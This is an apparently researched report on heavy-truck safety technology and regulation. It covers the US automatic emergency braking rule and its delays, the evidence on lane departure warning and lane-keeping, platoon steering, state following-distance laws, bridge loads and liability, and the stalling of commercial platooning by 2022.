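About three-quarters of the lives saved by the rule would come from delivery vans, utility trucks and other medium vehicles, most of which Congress had not ordered the agencies to cover. The heaviest trucks run into the vehicle ahead about as often as medium ones do, and kill slightly more people when they do. Yet the rule would prevent only about a fifth of these crashes, while NHTSA thought AEB could avoid 38 to 49 percent. The mandate probably adds less for the heaviest trucks because many new tractors come with AEB anyway.

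The 155 deaths are about 3 percent of the 5,340 deaths in large-truck crashes in 2024. The estimate is cautious in leaving out crashes that AEB would make less severe but not prevent, and crashes on icy roads, after a sudden lane change or into a motorcycle, where the agencies were less sure how the system would perform. But it also leaves out any crashes that false braking might cause and any loss of performance as sensors age, because the agencies couldn't quantify either.

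The agencies put the cost at $353 million a year. That is about $450 for each of the roughly 787,000 heavy vehicles sold annually in 2018 and 2019, including those whose makers already fit the equipment. They estimated the benefits at $2.94 billion a year if future savings are discounted at 3 percent annually, or $2.16 billion at 7 percent. At 3 percent, savings on vehicle damage and traffic jams alone would exceed the cost of the equipment. Total benefits are at least six times the cost at either rate, so they would still exceed it if AEB prevented only half as many crashes as the agencies expected.

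### Supporters and opponents

NTSB supported nearly every part of the proposal, including the strict no-contact standard and the coverage of medium trucks, but also asked for tests with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, on curves, in darkness and in bad weather. In the Mt. Pleasant crash, three heavy vehicles on a curve in light snow failed to detect an overturned motorcoach in the road. A truck could pass every proposed test and still fail to detect an overturned motorcoach, because the only test target was the rear of a compact car, either stopped or driving straight ahead.

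NTSB also argued that the best way to warn drivers sooner was to require radio links between vehicles. Such a link could alert a truck to a hazard that its own radar can't yet detect. Platoons depend on the same kind of technology. NTSB urged NHTSA to pursue the requirement separately so that it would not delay the braking rule.

Its main objection was to the timetable. It calculated that some manufacturers would have until 2029 or later to comply, and disputed that so long a delay was in the public interest because it believed available systems could already pass the tests.

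The American Trucking Associations, the main trade group for trucking companies, called the proposal "timely and appropriate", according to Transport Topics' *Feds Move to Require AEBs for Heavy Trucks*. Truckinginfo reported that the group had urged manufacturers in 2015 to make AEB standard and had supported a 2021 bill to require it on new trucks above 26,000 pounds. A mandate costs the group's larger members little if they already buy the equipment, and it requires their competitors to buy it too.

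Truckinginfo reported that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who drive their own trucks, disagreed. NTSB noted that parts of the industry feared false braking and that opponents of a mandate had cited reports of it. The board called such incidents relatively rare, but asked NHTSA to explain in the final rule why the benefits outweighed them. Small operators also have reason to be wary of maintenance. The agencies treated its cost as too small to count, but someone with a single truck loses income whenever a faulty sensor puts it in the workshop.

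Even without a mandate, AEB was already widely available on tractors and motorcoaches by 2023. Nearly every maker of medium trucks offered it on at least one model in each weight class, though only two made it standard on any of them. NTSB most often rated manufacturers' responses to its 2015 request "acceptable", but it remained concerned about the slow pace. Daimler's public objection was to the steel-plate test.

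### The delays of 2026

The rule was still pending three years later. The government's regulatory agenda of 3 July 2026 listed a supplemental proposal for publication that month, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging are on DOT’s to-do list*. Agencies issue one when they have substantially changed a proposal or when a long time has passed since the original. The supplemental proposal had still not appeared by early December.

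The agenda describes a revised proposal to "require and/or standardize" the performance of AEB on heavy trucks. That wording would allow the agencies to set standards for AEB on some trucks without requiring manufacturers to install it. The 2021 law rules out that option for tractors and large buses but not for medium trucks, which account for most of the estimated benefit.

The government's handling of a separate rule for cars and other vehicles up to 10,000 pounds suggests that it is leaning toward giving manufacturers more time. The Department of Transportation completed that rule in 2024 and set a deadline of September 2029. The rule requires AEB to work at up to 90 mph and to avoid both vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers.

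NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay to preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which AEB had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and on whether the requirements were practicable, so the delay may not be the only change.

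Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, one of the groups behind the 2015 truck petition, called the delay unnecessary. In the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), its president, Cathy Chase, pointed out that 90 percent of new cars already had some form of AEB and that the 2024 rule had given the industry more than five years to comply. She also found it confounding that the same department was speeding up the approval of driverless vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

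The 90 percent figure doesn't refute NHTSA's argument, because a car with AEB can still fail at high speed or in the dark. But the test results don't fully justify the delay. Regulators set deadlines years ahead so that manufacturers will improve systems that can't yet pass, and manufacturers had four more years to improve on their 2025 models.

The same reasoning could weaken the truck rule. The 2023 proposal has no tests in darkness or with pedestrians, so it avoids some of the carmakers' concerns, but it requires trucks to avoid collisions completely at up to 100 km/h, even though they take longer to stop than cars. If the agencies kept the original timetable and published a final rule by the end of August 2027, manufacturers would have to fit AEB to new tractors from September 2030, almost 15 years after the EU made it compulsory on all new heavy trucks.

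## Lane departure warning and lane-keeping on heavy trucks

Lane departure warning (LDW) alerts a driver whose truck is drifting out of its lane, and lane-keeping also steers the truck back. Both address trucks that drift off the road while the lane ahead is clear, which automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not. Researchers have compared crash rates for thousands of trucks with and without warnings, but they have studied steering systems mostly in small track tests.

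### How a camera measures drift

A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and software picks out the painted lines as bright stripes on darker paving. The camera's height and angle are fixed, so the software can convert a stripe's position in the image into a distance on the road. It compares successive images to measure how fast the truck is moving sideways.

A US truck about 2.6 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has just over half a metre to spare on each side. The time before it crosses the line is roughly

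T = d / (v·sin θ)

where d is the distance to the line, v the truck's speed and θ the angle between its heading and the lane. At 65 mph, a heading error of one degree moves the truck sideways at half a metre per second, so it crosses the line in about a second. Curves matter too. If a truck carries straight on where the road begins to bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it crosses the line after about 33 metres, again in just over a second.

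A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react is too late in both cases, so a warning helps most when the truck drifts slowly. At a drift of 0.1 metres per second, the driver has about five seconds to react.

Lane departure warning (LDW) systems often play a sound like a rumble strip from the speaker on the side toward which the truck is drifting, and they stay silent when the turn signal is on, according to a 2017 review for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity (Camden, Medina-Flintsch and colleagues, *Leveraging Large-Truck Technology and Engineering to Realize Safety Gains*).

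### Steering a truck by computer

Most heavy trucks have hydraulic power steering. When the driver turns the wheel, a valve opens and oil pressure supplies most of the force that turns the front tyres. Only the driver can open that valve, so a lane-keeping system needs an electric motor that adds its own torque (turning force).

The extra torque can be small, because the hydraulics amplify it. *Haptic Lane-Keeping Assistance for Truck Driving* (Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) describes three designs in a Volvo truck. The simplest applied 1.5 newton-metres, a torque the driver can easily overpower and about what a 700-gram weight would exert hanging from the rim of the steering wheel. This design steered when the computer predicted that the truck would be 0.4 metres or more from the lane centre in 0.6 seconds. The second started at the same point but kept steering until the truck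 was within 0.15 metres of the centre. The third steered towards the centre all the time, harder as the error grew.

A semitrailer complicates matters because it cuts inside the tractor's path on a bend. At low speed, the trailer's axles run inside the path of the tractor's front axle by about

(a² + b²) / (2R)

where a is the tractor's wheelbase, b the distance from the coupling to the trailer's axles, and R the radius of the curve. With a at 6 metres, b at 12 and R at 250, that is 0.36 metres, or two-thirds of the spare room. On a 1,000-metre curve it is only 9 centimetres. At higher speeds the trailer's tyres slip outwards, which reduces the effect and can reverse it. A system that centres the tractor perfectly can therefore still put the trailer over the line.

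### What warnings prevent

A truck that drifts out of its lane can run off the road and possibly roll over, hit an oncoming vehicle head-on, or sideswipe a vehicle in another lane. Jermakian of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 2012 that lane departure warning on every large truck could prevent up to 10,000 crashes and 247 deaths a year in the United States. The 2023 automatic emergency braking proposal was expected to prevent about twice as many crashes but fewer deaths, though Jermakian was estimating lane departure warning's full potential.

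The best evidence from actual crashes comes from a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study, *Onboard Safety Systems Effectiveness Evaluation Final Report* (Hickman, Guo et al., 2013). It used records from 14 trucking companies for 2007 to 2009, covering 13 billion miles and 88,112 crashes, many of them minor. Analysts read the records and marked each crash that lane departure warning (LDW) might have prevented. The rates below come from the study's totals.

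| Crashes per million miles | Trucks with LDW | Trucks without LDW | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes LDW might have prevented | 0.099 | 0.192 | 48% lower |
| All other crashes | 5.03 | 6.71 | 25% lower |

Trucks with LDW also had a quarter fewer crashes of kinds the system does not address (second row), so they probably had safer drivers, better management or easier routes. If those advantages reduced every kind of crash equally, LDW itself prevented about 31 percent of the relevant ones. Hickman and colleagues adjusted for other differences in a statistical model, but they could correct only for what the companies recorded. Only 115 of the relevant crashes involved trucks with LDW, and large carriers dominated the sample.

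Camden and colleagues found 13 studies, which estimated that lane departure warning would prevent between 13 and 53 percent of relevant crashes. Most did not measure the change in actual crashes. Some used past crash records to judge which crashes a warning might have prevented, and others counted near misses. In a University of Michigan trial, 18 drivers covered about 88,000 miles with the warnings off and 410,000 with them on. The researchers estimated that the warnings would prevent 36 percent of departures off the right side of the road, and 29 percent of departures off the left side and sideswipes with oncoming vehicles.

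An expert panel advised the AAA Foundation to assume that LDW is 30 or 47.8 percent effective and costs $1,000 per truck. On those assumptions, fitting LDW to all new large trucks would bring benefits worth 2.1 to 3.9 times its cost. Retrofitting older trucks would pay off less, and for single-unit trucks it would cost slightly more than it saved at 30 percent effectiveness. Even the weaker effect suggested by the table would therefore justify LDW on new trucks.

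A newer Virginia Tech study drew on more fleets but is harder to interpret. *Empirical ADAS Truck Crash Analyses Using Onboard Safety Monitoring Systems* (Routhier, 2024) describes its method, which used three years of data from SmartDrive, the fleet-camera company that also supplied IIHS. The study covered 54,250 trucks from 117 fleets, which drove 5.72 billion miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Empirical Study Found Trucks with Lane Departure Warning Technology Had 21 Percent* (2024) reports a crash rate 21 percent lower with LDW and about 40 percent lower with AEB.

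The 21 percent figure for LDW is implausibly large as the effect of a lane warning alone. Another researcher, Kingsley, reviewed 1,070 truck crashes from a federal study of crash causes and found that LDW could have prevented only 6.1 percent. Some of the 21 percent probably reflects better-run fleets and other safety equipment on the same trucks.

### Thin evidence for steering

Roozendaal and colleagues had 15 Volvo employees drive a truck at 85 km/h round a 6.3-kilometre test track, with and without a distracting task on a tablet. Distracted drivers left the lane about once per section of track without assistance, and about 0.35 times with any of the three assistance designs. Attentive drivers stayed closer to the centre with assistance, but did not leave the lane significantly less often. The truck had no trailer, each session lasted under two hours, and all the driving was in daylight.

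NHTSA's track tests of a medium-duty truck with lane-keeping gave weaker results. In the 72 km/h runs Svenson reported, the truck often crossed the line even when drifting at only 0.2 metres per second, once by 0.44 metres. At 0.6 metres per second it crossed by as much as 1.64 metres, nearly halfway across the next lane, and in at least one run the system made no correction.

The evidence here is much thinner than for AEB, which NHTSA has tested on many trucks and at many speeds. The crash studies above measured the effect of warnings, so they give no direct estimate of how many crashes lane-keeping prevents. Heavy Duty Trucking reported an estimate that automated steering could save up to $3,700 per truck per year in crash costs, but it came from Bosch, which supplies steering systems. Ten years after publishing Hickman and colleagues' results, FMCSA (2023) described the available data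 on driver assistance in commercial vehicles generally as "only anecdotal and estimated".

### Nuisance alerts and missing lines

Drivers' most common complaint about lane departure warning (LDW) is that it goes off too often. Grove and colleagues examined 1,512 lane alerts in the first Virginia Tech field study of crash-avoidance systems.

| | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour | 2.4 | 14.5 |
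| Unintended drift | 22% | 34% |
| Deliberate lane departure | 76% | 65% |
| False alert | 2% | 1% |

The cameras rarely made errors in detecting the lane line. Most alerts sounded because a driver had crossed it on purpose without signalling, which happened about nine times an hour with brand B. The alerts can also wake a second driver asleep in the cab.

Using the turn signal would prevent most of these alerts, and a company can use the record of alerts to coach drivers who do not signal. Newer systems may alert less often. The trucks in NHTSA's later field study averaged about 1.3 lane activations an hour, though some may not have had a lane system.

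Drivers tend to switch off a system that annoys them. Ten of the 15 participants in Roozendaal and colleagues' study commented unfavourably on the simplest design, which applied torque suddenly. They preferred continuous steering, but seven disliked where it placed the truck. Without help, they drove about 20 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre, while the system steered them towards the middle. Letting drivers choose their position would remove that conflict, but a truck driven off-centre would have less room on one side.

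Worn paint and snow are harder to deal with because the camera must detect the lane line to measure drift, and radar can't replace it because radar does not detect paint. These failures come when drivers most need help. The practical answer is to tell the driver when the system isn't working and to treat it as an aid that will sometimes be unavailable.

### Attention at Level 2

A truck that combines continuous lane-keeping with adaptive cruise control operates at Level 2, where the driver must supervise constantly. Drivers with little to do may stop watching the road. In *Test Drive*, Park (2019) describes driving a Freightliner Cascadia hands-free with Daimler's lane-keeping system, although drivers are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel.

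The evidence on attention comes mainly from cars. IIHS describes a four-week trial in which volunteers driving a Volvo S90 were more likely, in the second part of the trial, to take their eyes or hands off driving when using lane-centring than when driving manually or when using the same system earlier. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* found that drivers who were new to the technology and had ample training kept their attention on the road. Both results are consistent with attention declining as drivers become familiar with the system. That would be a particular concern for truck drivers, who may spend 11 hours a day at the wheel.

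Car makers already monitor drivers to some extent. In *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a study of 47 vehicles, one common reason systems prompted drivers to take over was too little hand contact with the wheel. Hand sensors are cheap, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. A camera aimed at the driver's face can detect that, but it reduces the driver's privacy. Neither method can detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

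### What the rules require

The 2009 EU law that made AEB compulsory on heavy vehicles also requires LDW. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 351/2012* (2012) set the details, which later EU law has replaced. It exempted city buses, off-road vehicles, some light tractors and any vehicle with more than three axles, because the Commission expected little benefit from fitting LDW to them.

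The tests match those in UNECE's *Regulation No 130* (2014), the United Nations rule for trucks and buses. Lane departure warning must work at least at speeds above 60 km/h and on curves with a radius as small as 250 metres. In the test, the truck drifts across a line in good condition at 65 km/h on a flat, dry surface. The warning must sound before the front tyre is more than 0.3 metres beyond the line.

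That limit is generous, because a truck 0.3 metres over the line has only about 0.2 metres left before it touches a truck centred in the next lane. Drifting sideways at half a metre per second, it closes that distance in less than half a second. The rule also allows an off switch, as long as the system comes back on at the next start, whereas NHTSA's proposed AEB standard would probably forbid one. The rule does not require LDW to work on lines the driver cannot see, such as those under snow.

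Neither rule requires a heavy truck to steer itself back into its lane. The EU does require emergency lane-keeping on cars and vans. TRL (2025), a British transport consultancy, describes this system as steering only when a departure is imminent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) gave vehicles with hydraulic steering two extra years to comply, but required lane departure warning in the meantime.

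In the United States, LDW is optional on heavy trucks, and only half of the trucks in the first Virginia Tech field study had it. NHTSA has developed a test procedure for heavy vehicles and tried it on two systems, but has not turned it into a requirement. The 2023 AEB proposal does not cover lane systems.

### Steering the trucks in a platoon

Ordinary lane-keeping relies on a view of the road ahead, but in a platoon the trailer in front blocks most of a following truck's view. If the follower is 50 feet (15 metres) behind, with its camera 1.5 metres back from the bumper and both trucks centred in the lane, the trailer's corners and wheels hide the lane lines beyond about 23 metres, which is 0.8 seconds of travel at 65 mph. At a 5-metre gap, the lines are hidden beyond 9 metres, or 0.3 seconds. The visible stretch may be enough to tell where the truck is in its lane, but it gives little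 warning of a bend.

The follower could copy the path of the truck ahead instead, as Europe's CHAUFFEUR project did with its "electronic tow bar", but errors can then add up. On the 250-metre curve, the leader's trailer runs 0.36 metres inside the leader's own path. If the second tractor follows the back of that trailer, its own trailer runs 0.72 metres inside, which already puts it over the line. The third truck's trailer runs 1.08 metres inside. Random errors also pass from truck to truck, and a controller that overreacts can amplify them, just as it can amplify braking. The followers also copy the leader if it drifts off the road.

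Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio can remove part of the problem by sending the follower the path of the leader's tractor, so that the follower does not have to infer it from the trailer. But the follower then has to know its own position to within a few centimetres, and ordinary satellite positioning can be off by a metre or more. It works better for the follower to use the leader's data to anticipate the bend and its own view of the nearby lines to correct its position. Each truck then measures its error from the road, so the errors do not accumulate. When snow or worn paint hides the lines, the follower has to copy the leader again, and needs a wider gap or a driver ready to steer.

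In most platoons, each following truck has a driver who steers it. This avoids these problems, but the driver must steer for hours behind another truck's trailer. A following truck with no driver needs a steering system that works even when the lane lines aren't visible.

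## Following-distance laws and permission to run convoys, 2013 to 2026

Nearly every traffic code forbids drivers to follow too closely, and legislators wrote those rules with human reactions in mind. A platoon with half-second gaps between trucks therefore breaks the law in many places, even if its brakes and radio link work well. When American research on truck convoys revived in 2013, no state had yet exempted linked trucks.

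### Four kinds of tailgating rule

Scribner's *Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning* (2019) sorts American following-distance rules into four kinds. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank that wants states to relax these rules, published the guide.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | Effect on two trucks 50 feet apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | For example, 300 feet between heavy trucks in Alabama | An offence |
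| Time | At least two seconds, in Alaska and Utah only | An offence |
| Room to enter | Space for an overtaking vehicle to pull in without danger | An offence in practice, since a 16-foot car would have about 17 feet at each end |
| Reasonable and prudent | Enough room to stop in an emergency | Depends on the police officer and the court |

Fixed following distances for trucks range from 100 feet in New Jersey and 150 in Maine to 500 in Michigan and Wisconsin, or from about one second to more than five at 65 mph. The shorter limits reduce a convoy's fuel saving only a little, since platoons with standard trailers kept most of their saving at 144 feet in the Canadian track tests. A 300-foot limit is about twice the longest gap in those tests.

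The "reasonable and prudent" test sets no minimum gap, which gives the police wide discretion. An operator could argue that a half-second gap is prudent for a machine that reacts in a tenth of a second, but only after an officer had stopped the truck. If the convoy crashed, the injured party's lawyer could argue to a jury that the gap was too short.

### How many states changed the law

Utah acted first, with a 2015 law that authorised testing of connected vehicles. In 2016 Florida ordered a study and a pilot, and Michigan became the first state to allow commercial platoons. States usually added a short exemption from the following-distance rule for every truck except the leader. Scribner told Fleet Owner in 2017 that six states had passed new laws. Kramer (2019) counted 19 states by April 2019, including those that allowed only tests, and Scribner listed 20 with exemptions that July.

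Montana's transport department commissioned the fullest recent survey, *Assessing The Impacts and Challenges of Truck Platooning on Highway Infrastructure* (Gaweesh, Eghan and colleagues, 2025), which counted 23 states with platooning laws in February 2025. The total is more reliable than the list of states. The list includes California, which allowed only tests, under a law due to expire in January 2024, and Florida, because of its 2016 pilot. It omits Texas and Oregon, although Scribner cites an exemption for each. Replacing California and Florida with Texas and Oregon keeps the total at 23, which is Scribner's 20 states plus Oklahoma, New Mexico and West Virginia.

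The survey also reports no explicit exemption in North Dakota, but *Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Review & Considerations* (Callon and Carroll, 2024), a paper for Montana's legislature, describes the state's 2019 law as excluding truck platoons from the following-distance rule. At least 23 states have therefore exempted linked trucks by statute. Maryland approves two-truck platoons through an administrative process.

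The clearest change since the survey came in Montana. A 2023 bill to bar platoons until the transport department had written rules passed the state's House but failed in its Senate. A similar bill passed its final Senate vote 29 to 20 in 2025, and the governor signed it on 3 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under Montana Code Annotated's *Platooning* (2025), the department must first study whether convoys can run safely given the state's terrain, extreme weather and communication networks. If it finds that they can, it must consult groups that include truckers, ranchers and tribal governments, and then write rules before platooning may begin. In October 2025 the department was still surveying the public, according to Land Line's *Montana officials considering truck platooning* (2025), so Montana does not yet belong in the count.

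### The conditions attached

Some states limit the number of trucks in a convoy. Kentucky, Mississippi and Oklahoma allow two, while Minnesota, Pennsylvania and West Virginia allow three. Many states also require the operator to file a plan. The convoy may run if officials do not reject the plan within 30 days in Michigan or 45 days in Arkansas. Minnesota's approvals last at most a year.

South Dakota charges $60 for a platooning permit and restricts platoons to interstate highways. Permits are not valid when the road is slippery or visibility falls below half a mile, and platoons may not use Interstate 90 during the Sturgis Motorcycle Rally. Louisiana bans platoons from two-lane highways. *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning With Existing Infrastructure* (2026) identifies the danger on undivided roads, where a driver has to use the oncoming lane to overtake a convoy. Three 70-foot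 trucks with 50-foot gaps stretch 310 feet, 240 feet more than one truck, so a car passing them at 70 mph while they travel at 55 mph would spend about 11 more seconds in the oncoming lane than if it passed a single truck.

Requiring a driver in every cab is the costliest condition, because it rules out any saving on wages and leaves fuel as the main benefit. ITS America, a transport-technology association, counted 15 jurisdictions with this requirement in late 2023, though the wording behind some of the entries is ambiguous. A former employee of Locomation, which developed convoys with fewer drivers, led the work. The list is out of date for Arkansas, which amended its law in 2023 to require a driver only in the lead truck. Kentucky's legislature passed a similar bill that year, but the governor vetoed it.

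Several of the 15, including Florida, let a truck drive alone with nobody aboard, yet require a driver in a truck that follows another in a platoon. ITS America calls this perverse. The likely reason is that legislators wrote the platooning laws with Level 1 systems in mind and did not revise them when they permitted driverless vehicles.

### Georgia, Pennsylvania and Missouri

| | Georgia | Pennsylvania | Missouri |
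|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 2017 exemption for all but the lead vehicle | 2018 exemption for all but the lead vehicle | Trucks must stay 300 feet apart |
| Platoon size | No limit in the exemption | Three | No platooning law |
| Approval | None | Plan filed with the state | None available |
| Drivers | No special rule | One in each vehicle | Ordinary rules |
| Roads | No special limit | Interstates and other limited-access roads, unless the state authorises more | Ordinary rules |

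Georgia's law exempts the following vehicles in a platoon from the tailgating rule. It defines a platoon as a group of vehicles that use V2V communication to coordinate their braking, acceleration and spacing. It sets no minimum gap and no standard for brakes or radio delay, so the operator decides how close is safe. That suits a careful company with good engineers, but it gives the state little control over careless operators.

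Scribner's preferred wording for other states is even looser, exempting any following vehicle whose speed is "automatically coordinated" with the others. That could arguably cover two trucks on ordinary adaptive cruise control, without the radio link that makes a half-second gap workable.

Pennsylvania requires each truck to carry a visible marker and each operator to file a plan giving the order of the trucks, their expected weights, the gap, and whether each has disc or drum brakes. These details matter because the outcome of an emergency stop depends on which truck can stop in a shorter distance. The platoon may not carry hazardous materials, livestock, fluids, pipes or lumber, or run in tunnels or bad weather. It must separate at work zones, toll plazas, weigh stations and steep grades with special speed limits. It must also separate when other vehicles need room to join or leave the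 highway, so heavy traffic around closely spaced junctions could repeatedly break up a convoy and reduce its fuel savings.

Transport Topics' *States Passing Legislation to Clear Way for Platooning Tests* reports that Missouri lawmakers voted overwhelmingly in 2016 to suspend the state's 300-foot following distance, but ITS America found the rule still in place in late 2023. Two linked trucks may drive through the state 300 feet apart. At 65 mph that is a gap of 3.1 seconds, which radar can control without a radio link. Neighbouring Illinois has no exemption either and relies on a "reasonable and prudent" test. Attempts to clarify that test for platoons failed, so an operator there cannot know in advance whether a close gap is lawful.

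### Crossing state lines

A company running three linked trucks from Chicago to Atlanta through Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee would face different rules in each state. In Illinois, the drivers would be wise to keep an ordinary following distance. Indiana requires an approved plan and a licensed driver in each truck. At the Kentucky border, the third truck has to drop out, and the remaining two need markers and a separate plan for that state's police and transport department. Tennessee requires markers and a third plan, while Georgia has none of these requirements.

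The company would design the whole trip around the strictest state, with a driver in each of the two trucks even in Georgia. To remove the second driver, a company would have to change its route or put someone in the cab for most of the journey. The paperwork costs about the same for one convoy as for a hundred, so it burdens small operators and early trials most.

*State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review for the District of Columbia, found that automated vehicles in general also face a patchwork of state rules on testing, permits and operators. A September 2026 federal strategy includes plans for cross-state freight corridors (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). The strategy covers automated trucks broadly, and the states' following-distance laws remain in force.

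Differences between state laws made convoys harder to run, but probably did not prevent them on their own. By mid-2019 the states with exemptions formed an unbroken block from Texas through the South to Michigan that included some of the country's busiest freight routes. In 2016 Richard Bishop, a consultant affiliated with Auburn University, told Transport Topics that there were already "enough states where it's allowed" to make a market for the right fleets, and he expected commercial platoons as early as 2017.

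### Europe's separate permissions

Europe has the same difficulty across national borders. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries apply, requires a driver to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. Outside towns, heavy vehicles must also leave room for an overtaking vehicle to pull in, although authorities may exempt certain convoys from this second requirement. The convention specifies no distance, and national rules differ. Germany requires trucks above 3.5 tonnes to stay 50 metres apart on motorways at speeds above 50 km/h. France also requires 50 metres for heavy vehicles outside towns. The Netherlands sets no fixed distance but requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear.

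At 80 km/h, a 50-metre gap lasts 2.25 seconds, and a half-second gap is 11 metres. The convoys in the 2016 European Truck Platooning Challenge therefore needed exemptions from each country they crossed. Scania's trucks, which started in Sweden, also needed consent from Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. The exemptions covered only that event, so a haulier who wanted to repeat the trip commercially would have had to apply for new ones.

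The EU's 2019 vehicle-safety regulation, Regulation 2019/2144, defines platooning as linking vehicles in a convoy that automatically keeps a set, close distance, with little or no action from the drivers. It calls for technical specifications for automated vehicles, including a harmonised data format so that trucks of different makes could platoon together. Its preamble states that platooning will need harmonised rules. But the regulation sets no legal gap and does not permit drivers in any country to follow more closely, so a truck could meet every EU technical requirement and still break the German 50-metre rule.

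### Two trucks on one bridge

State engineers also cared about the gap because it affects the load on bridges. A truck that obeys the weight limit is safe on an ordinary bridge, but a truck following closely can put a second 80,000-pound load on the same span. Florida's 2016 study was to examine platooning's effect on bridges and pavement, and Pennsylvania requires at least 40 feet between platooning trucks on bridges.

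The size of the effect depends on the length of the span. On a simple beam of length L, supported at both ends, a load P at a distance x from the middle adds P·(L/2 − x)/2 to the bending at mid-span. Loads beyond the ends of the beam add nothing. The table gives the increase in the greatest bending at mid-span for two 72-foot trucks, compared with one. Each truck has 12,000 pounds on the front axle, 4 feet behind the front bumper, and 34,000 pounds on each of the two rear axle groups, 22 and 62 feet behind the bumper.

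| Gap between trucks | 100-foot span | 200-foot span |
|---|---|---|
| 20 feet | None | 34% |
| 40 feet | None | 16% |
| 50 feet | None | 10% |
| 100 feet | None | None |

On the shorter span, the second truck is too far back to add to the bending at any of these gaps. On the longer span, Pennsylvania's 40-foot minimum gap removes about half of the extra bending that a 20-foot gap would cause.

The calculation leaves out several effects that could make matters worse. Where a beam runs continuously over a pier, trucks on either side of the pier add to the bending above it. Linked trucks also brake together, which pushes the deck forwards with twice the force. But engineers now design American highway bridges for a heavy truck plus a continuous load along the lane, which leaves a wide margin. The concern is mainly with older, longer bridges.

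The Oregon Department of Transportation proposed a study for its 2026 fiscal year to turn earlier computer modelling into lookup charts, adding span lengths and truck spacings if needed. Such charts would let a state restrict only the bridges that need it. A platoon could then widen its gap to 100 feet before a weak span, if its software had the span's location.

### Who pays after a crash

An exemption from the tailgating rule protects the following driver from a fine but does not settle who pays if the truck hits the one ahead. Gaweesh and colleagues compared state platooning laws on 14 points, including weather limits and fees, but not on liability. They recommended that new laws make the driver mainly responsible when a person controls the truck, and suggested that the manufacturer or technology provider might be responsible for failures of the automated system.

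That division is hard to apply to a Level 1 platoon, where the driver steers and the computer brakes. In many American states, courts presume that the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end crash unless the evidence shows otherwise. At a half-second gap, that driver could not have prevented the collision by braking after the computer failed. The fault could lie with several others:

- the haulier, if it put a truck with weak brakes behind one with strong brakes
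- the maker of the lead truck, if its emergency braking reacted to an overhead sign
- the supplier of the radio or control software, if a message arrived late and the follower did not drop back
- another motorist, who cut into the gap and braked

When one company owns both trucks in a platoon, someone injured in a nearby car can usually claim from that company, which can then seek compensation from its suppliers. If the trucks belong to different companies, each has a reason to blame the other. A haulier would need to know the condition of the other company's brakes before agreeing to lead or follow, and would want a contract that settled liability in advance.

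Michigan's law provides that the lead truck in a platoon is not towing the others and that the platoon is not a single combination of vehicles. Without that clause, a lawyer might argue that the leader was responsible for the whole line, or that two trucks of legal length had become one illegally long vehicle. West Virginia treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's legal driver, which leaves open who pays for the system's mistakes.

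Insurance requirements ensure that money is available for claims, but they don't determine who is liable. The minimums ITS America lists for automated commercial vehicles range from no special minimum in many states to $10 million per vehicle in Michigan. In the EU, national law determines fault on the road, while a 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

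Any of these rules would depend on evidence from both trucks. Investigators would need to know, to within about a tenth of a second, when the leader began braking, when its message reached the follower, and when the follower's brakes responded. Most states do not mention data recording. Deadlines for reporting a crash range from immediately to 30 days, the limit in Missouri. By then, a truck back in service could have overwritten its records.

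## Why commercial platooning stalled, 2016 to 2022

In 2016, Peloton Technology of Mountain View, California, announced that it would be the first to sell platooning equipment to hauliers, starting in 2017. Michigan had just allowed commercial platoons and other states were changing their laws, so the timing looked good. By mid-2018, Peloton had postponed the launch to the end of that year. In the summer of 2021, it shut down and began liquidation.

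Peloton's system linked two trucks by radio, with a driver steering each one. An operations centre had to approve each link, and allowed platooning only when the road, weather and traffic were suitable. In 2015 Peloton raised $16 million from investors that included the venture arms of Intel, UPS and Volvo. Its evidence included a 2013 test on Interstate 80 in Utah, in which the leader saved 4.5 percent of its fuel and the follower 10 percent, at 64 mph and 36 feet apart. At that speed, the follower covers 36 feet in less than 0.4 seconds. Later trials in ordinary traffic used gaps roughly two to four times as long.

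Truck makers were losing interest before Peloton closed. *Does Truck Platooning Have a Future?* (Lockwood, 2019) describes how Martin Daum, the head of Daimler's truck business, changed position within a few months. In September 2018, he said that new tractor-trailers, which already had good aerodynamics, gained less from platooning than Daimler had expected, but that testing would continue. Early in 2019, he said that the company would not prioritise platooning for series production and that platoons saved considerable fuel "in an ideal world, but not in real-world traffic".

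By contrast, Christian Bergstrand, a project manager at the rival truck maker Scania, predicted "many semi-autonomous platooning trucks on European roads" before 2025, which did not happen. The two companies disagreed less about fuel than their forecasts suggest. Bergstrand said that ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), at a gap of about 1.5 seconds, already cut fuel use by 3 to 4 percent. Scania was counting on a platoon of four trucks with one driver to reach 10 percent or more, but Lockwood noted that no European country had yet legalised platooning of any kind.

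### Trials in ordinary traffic

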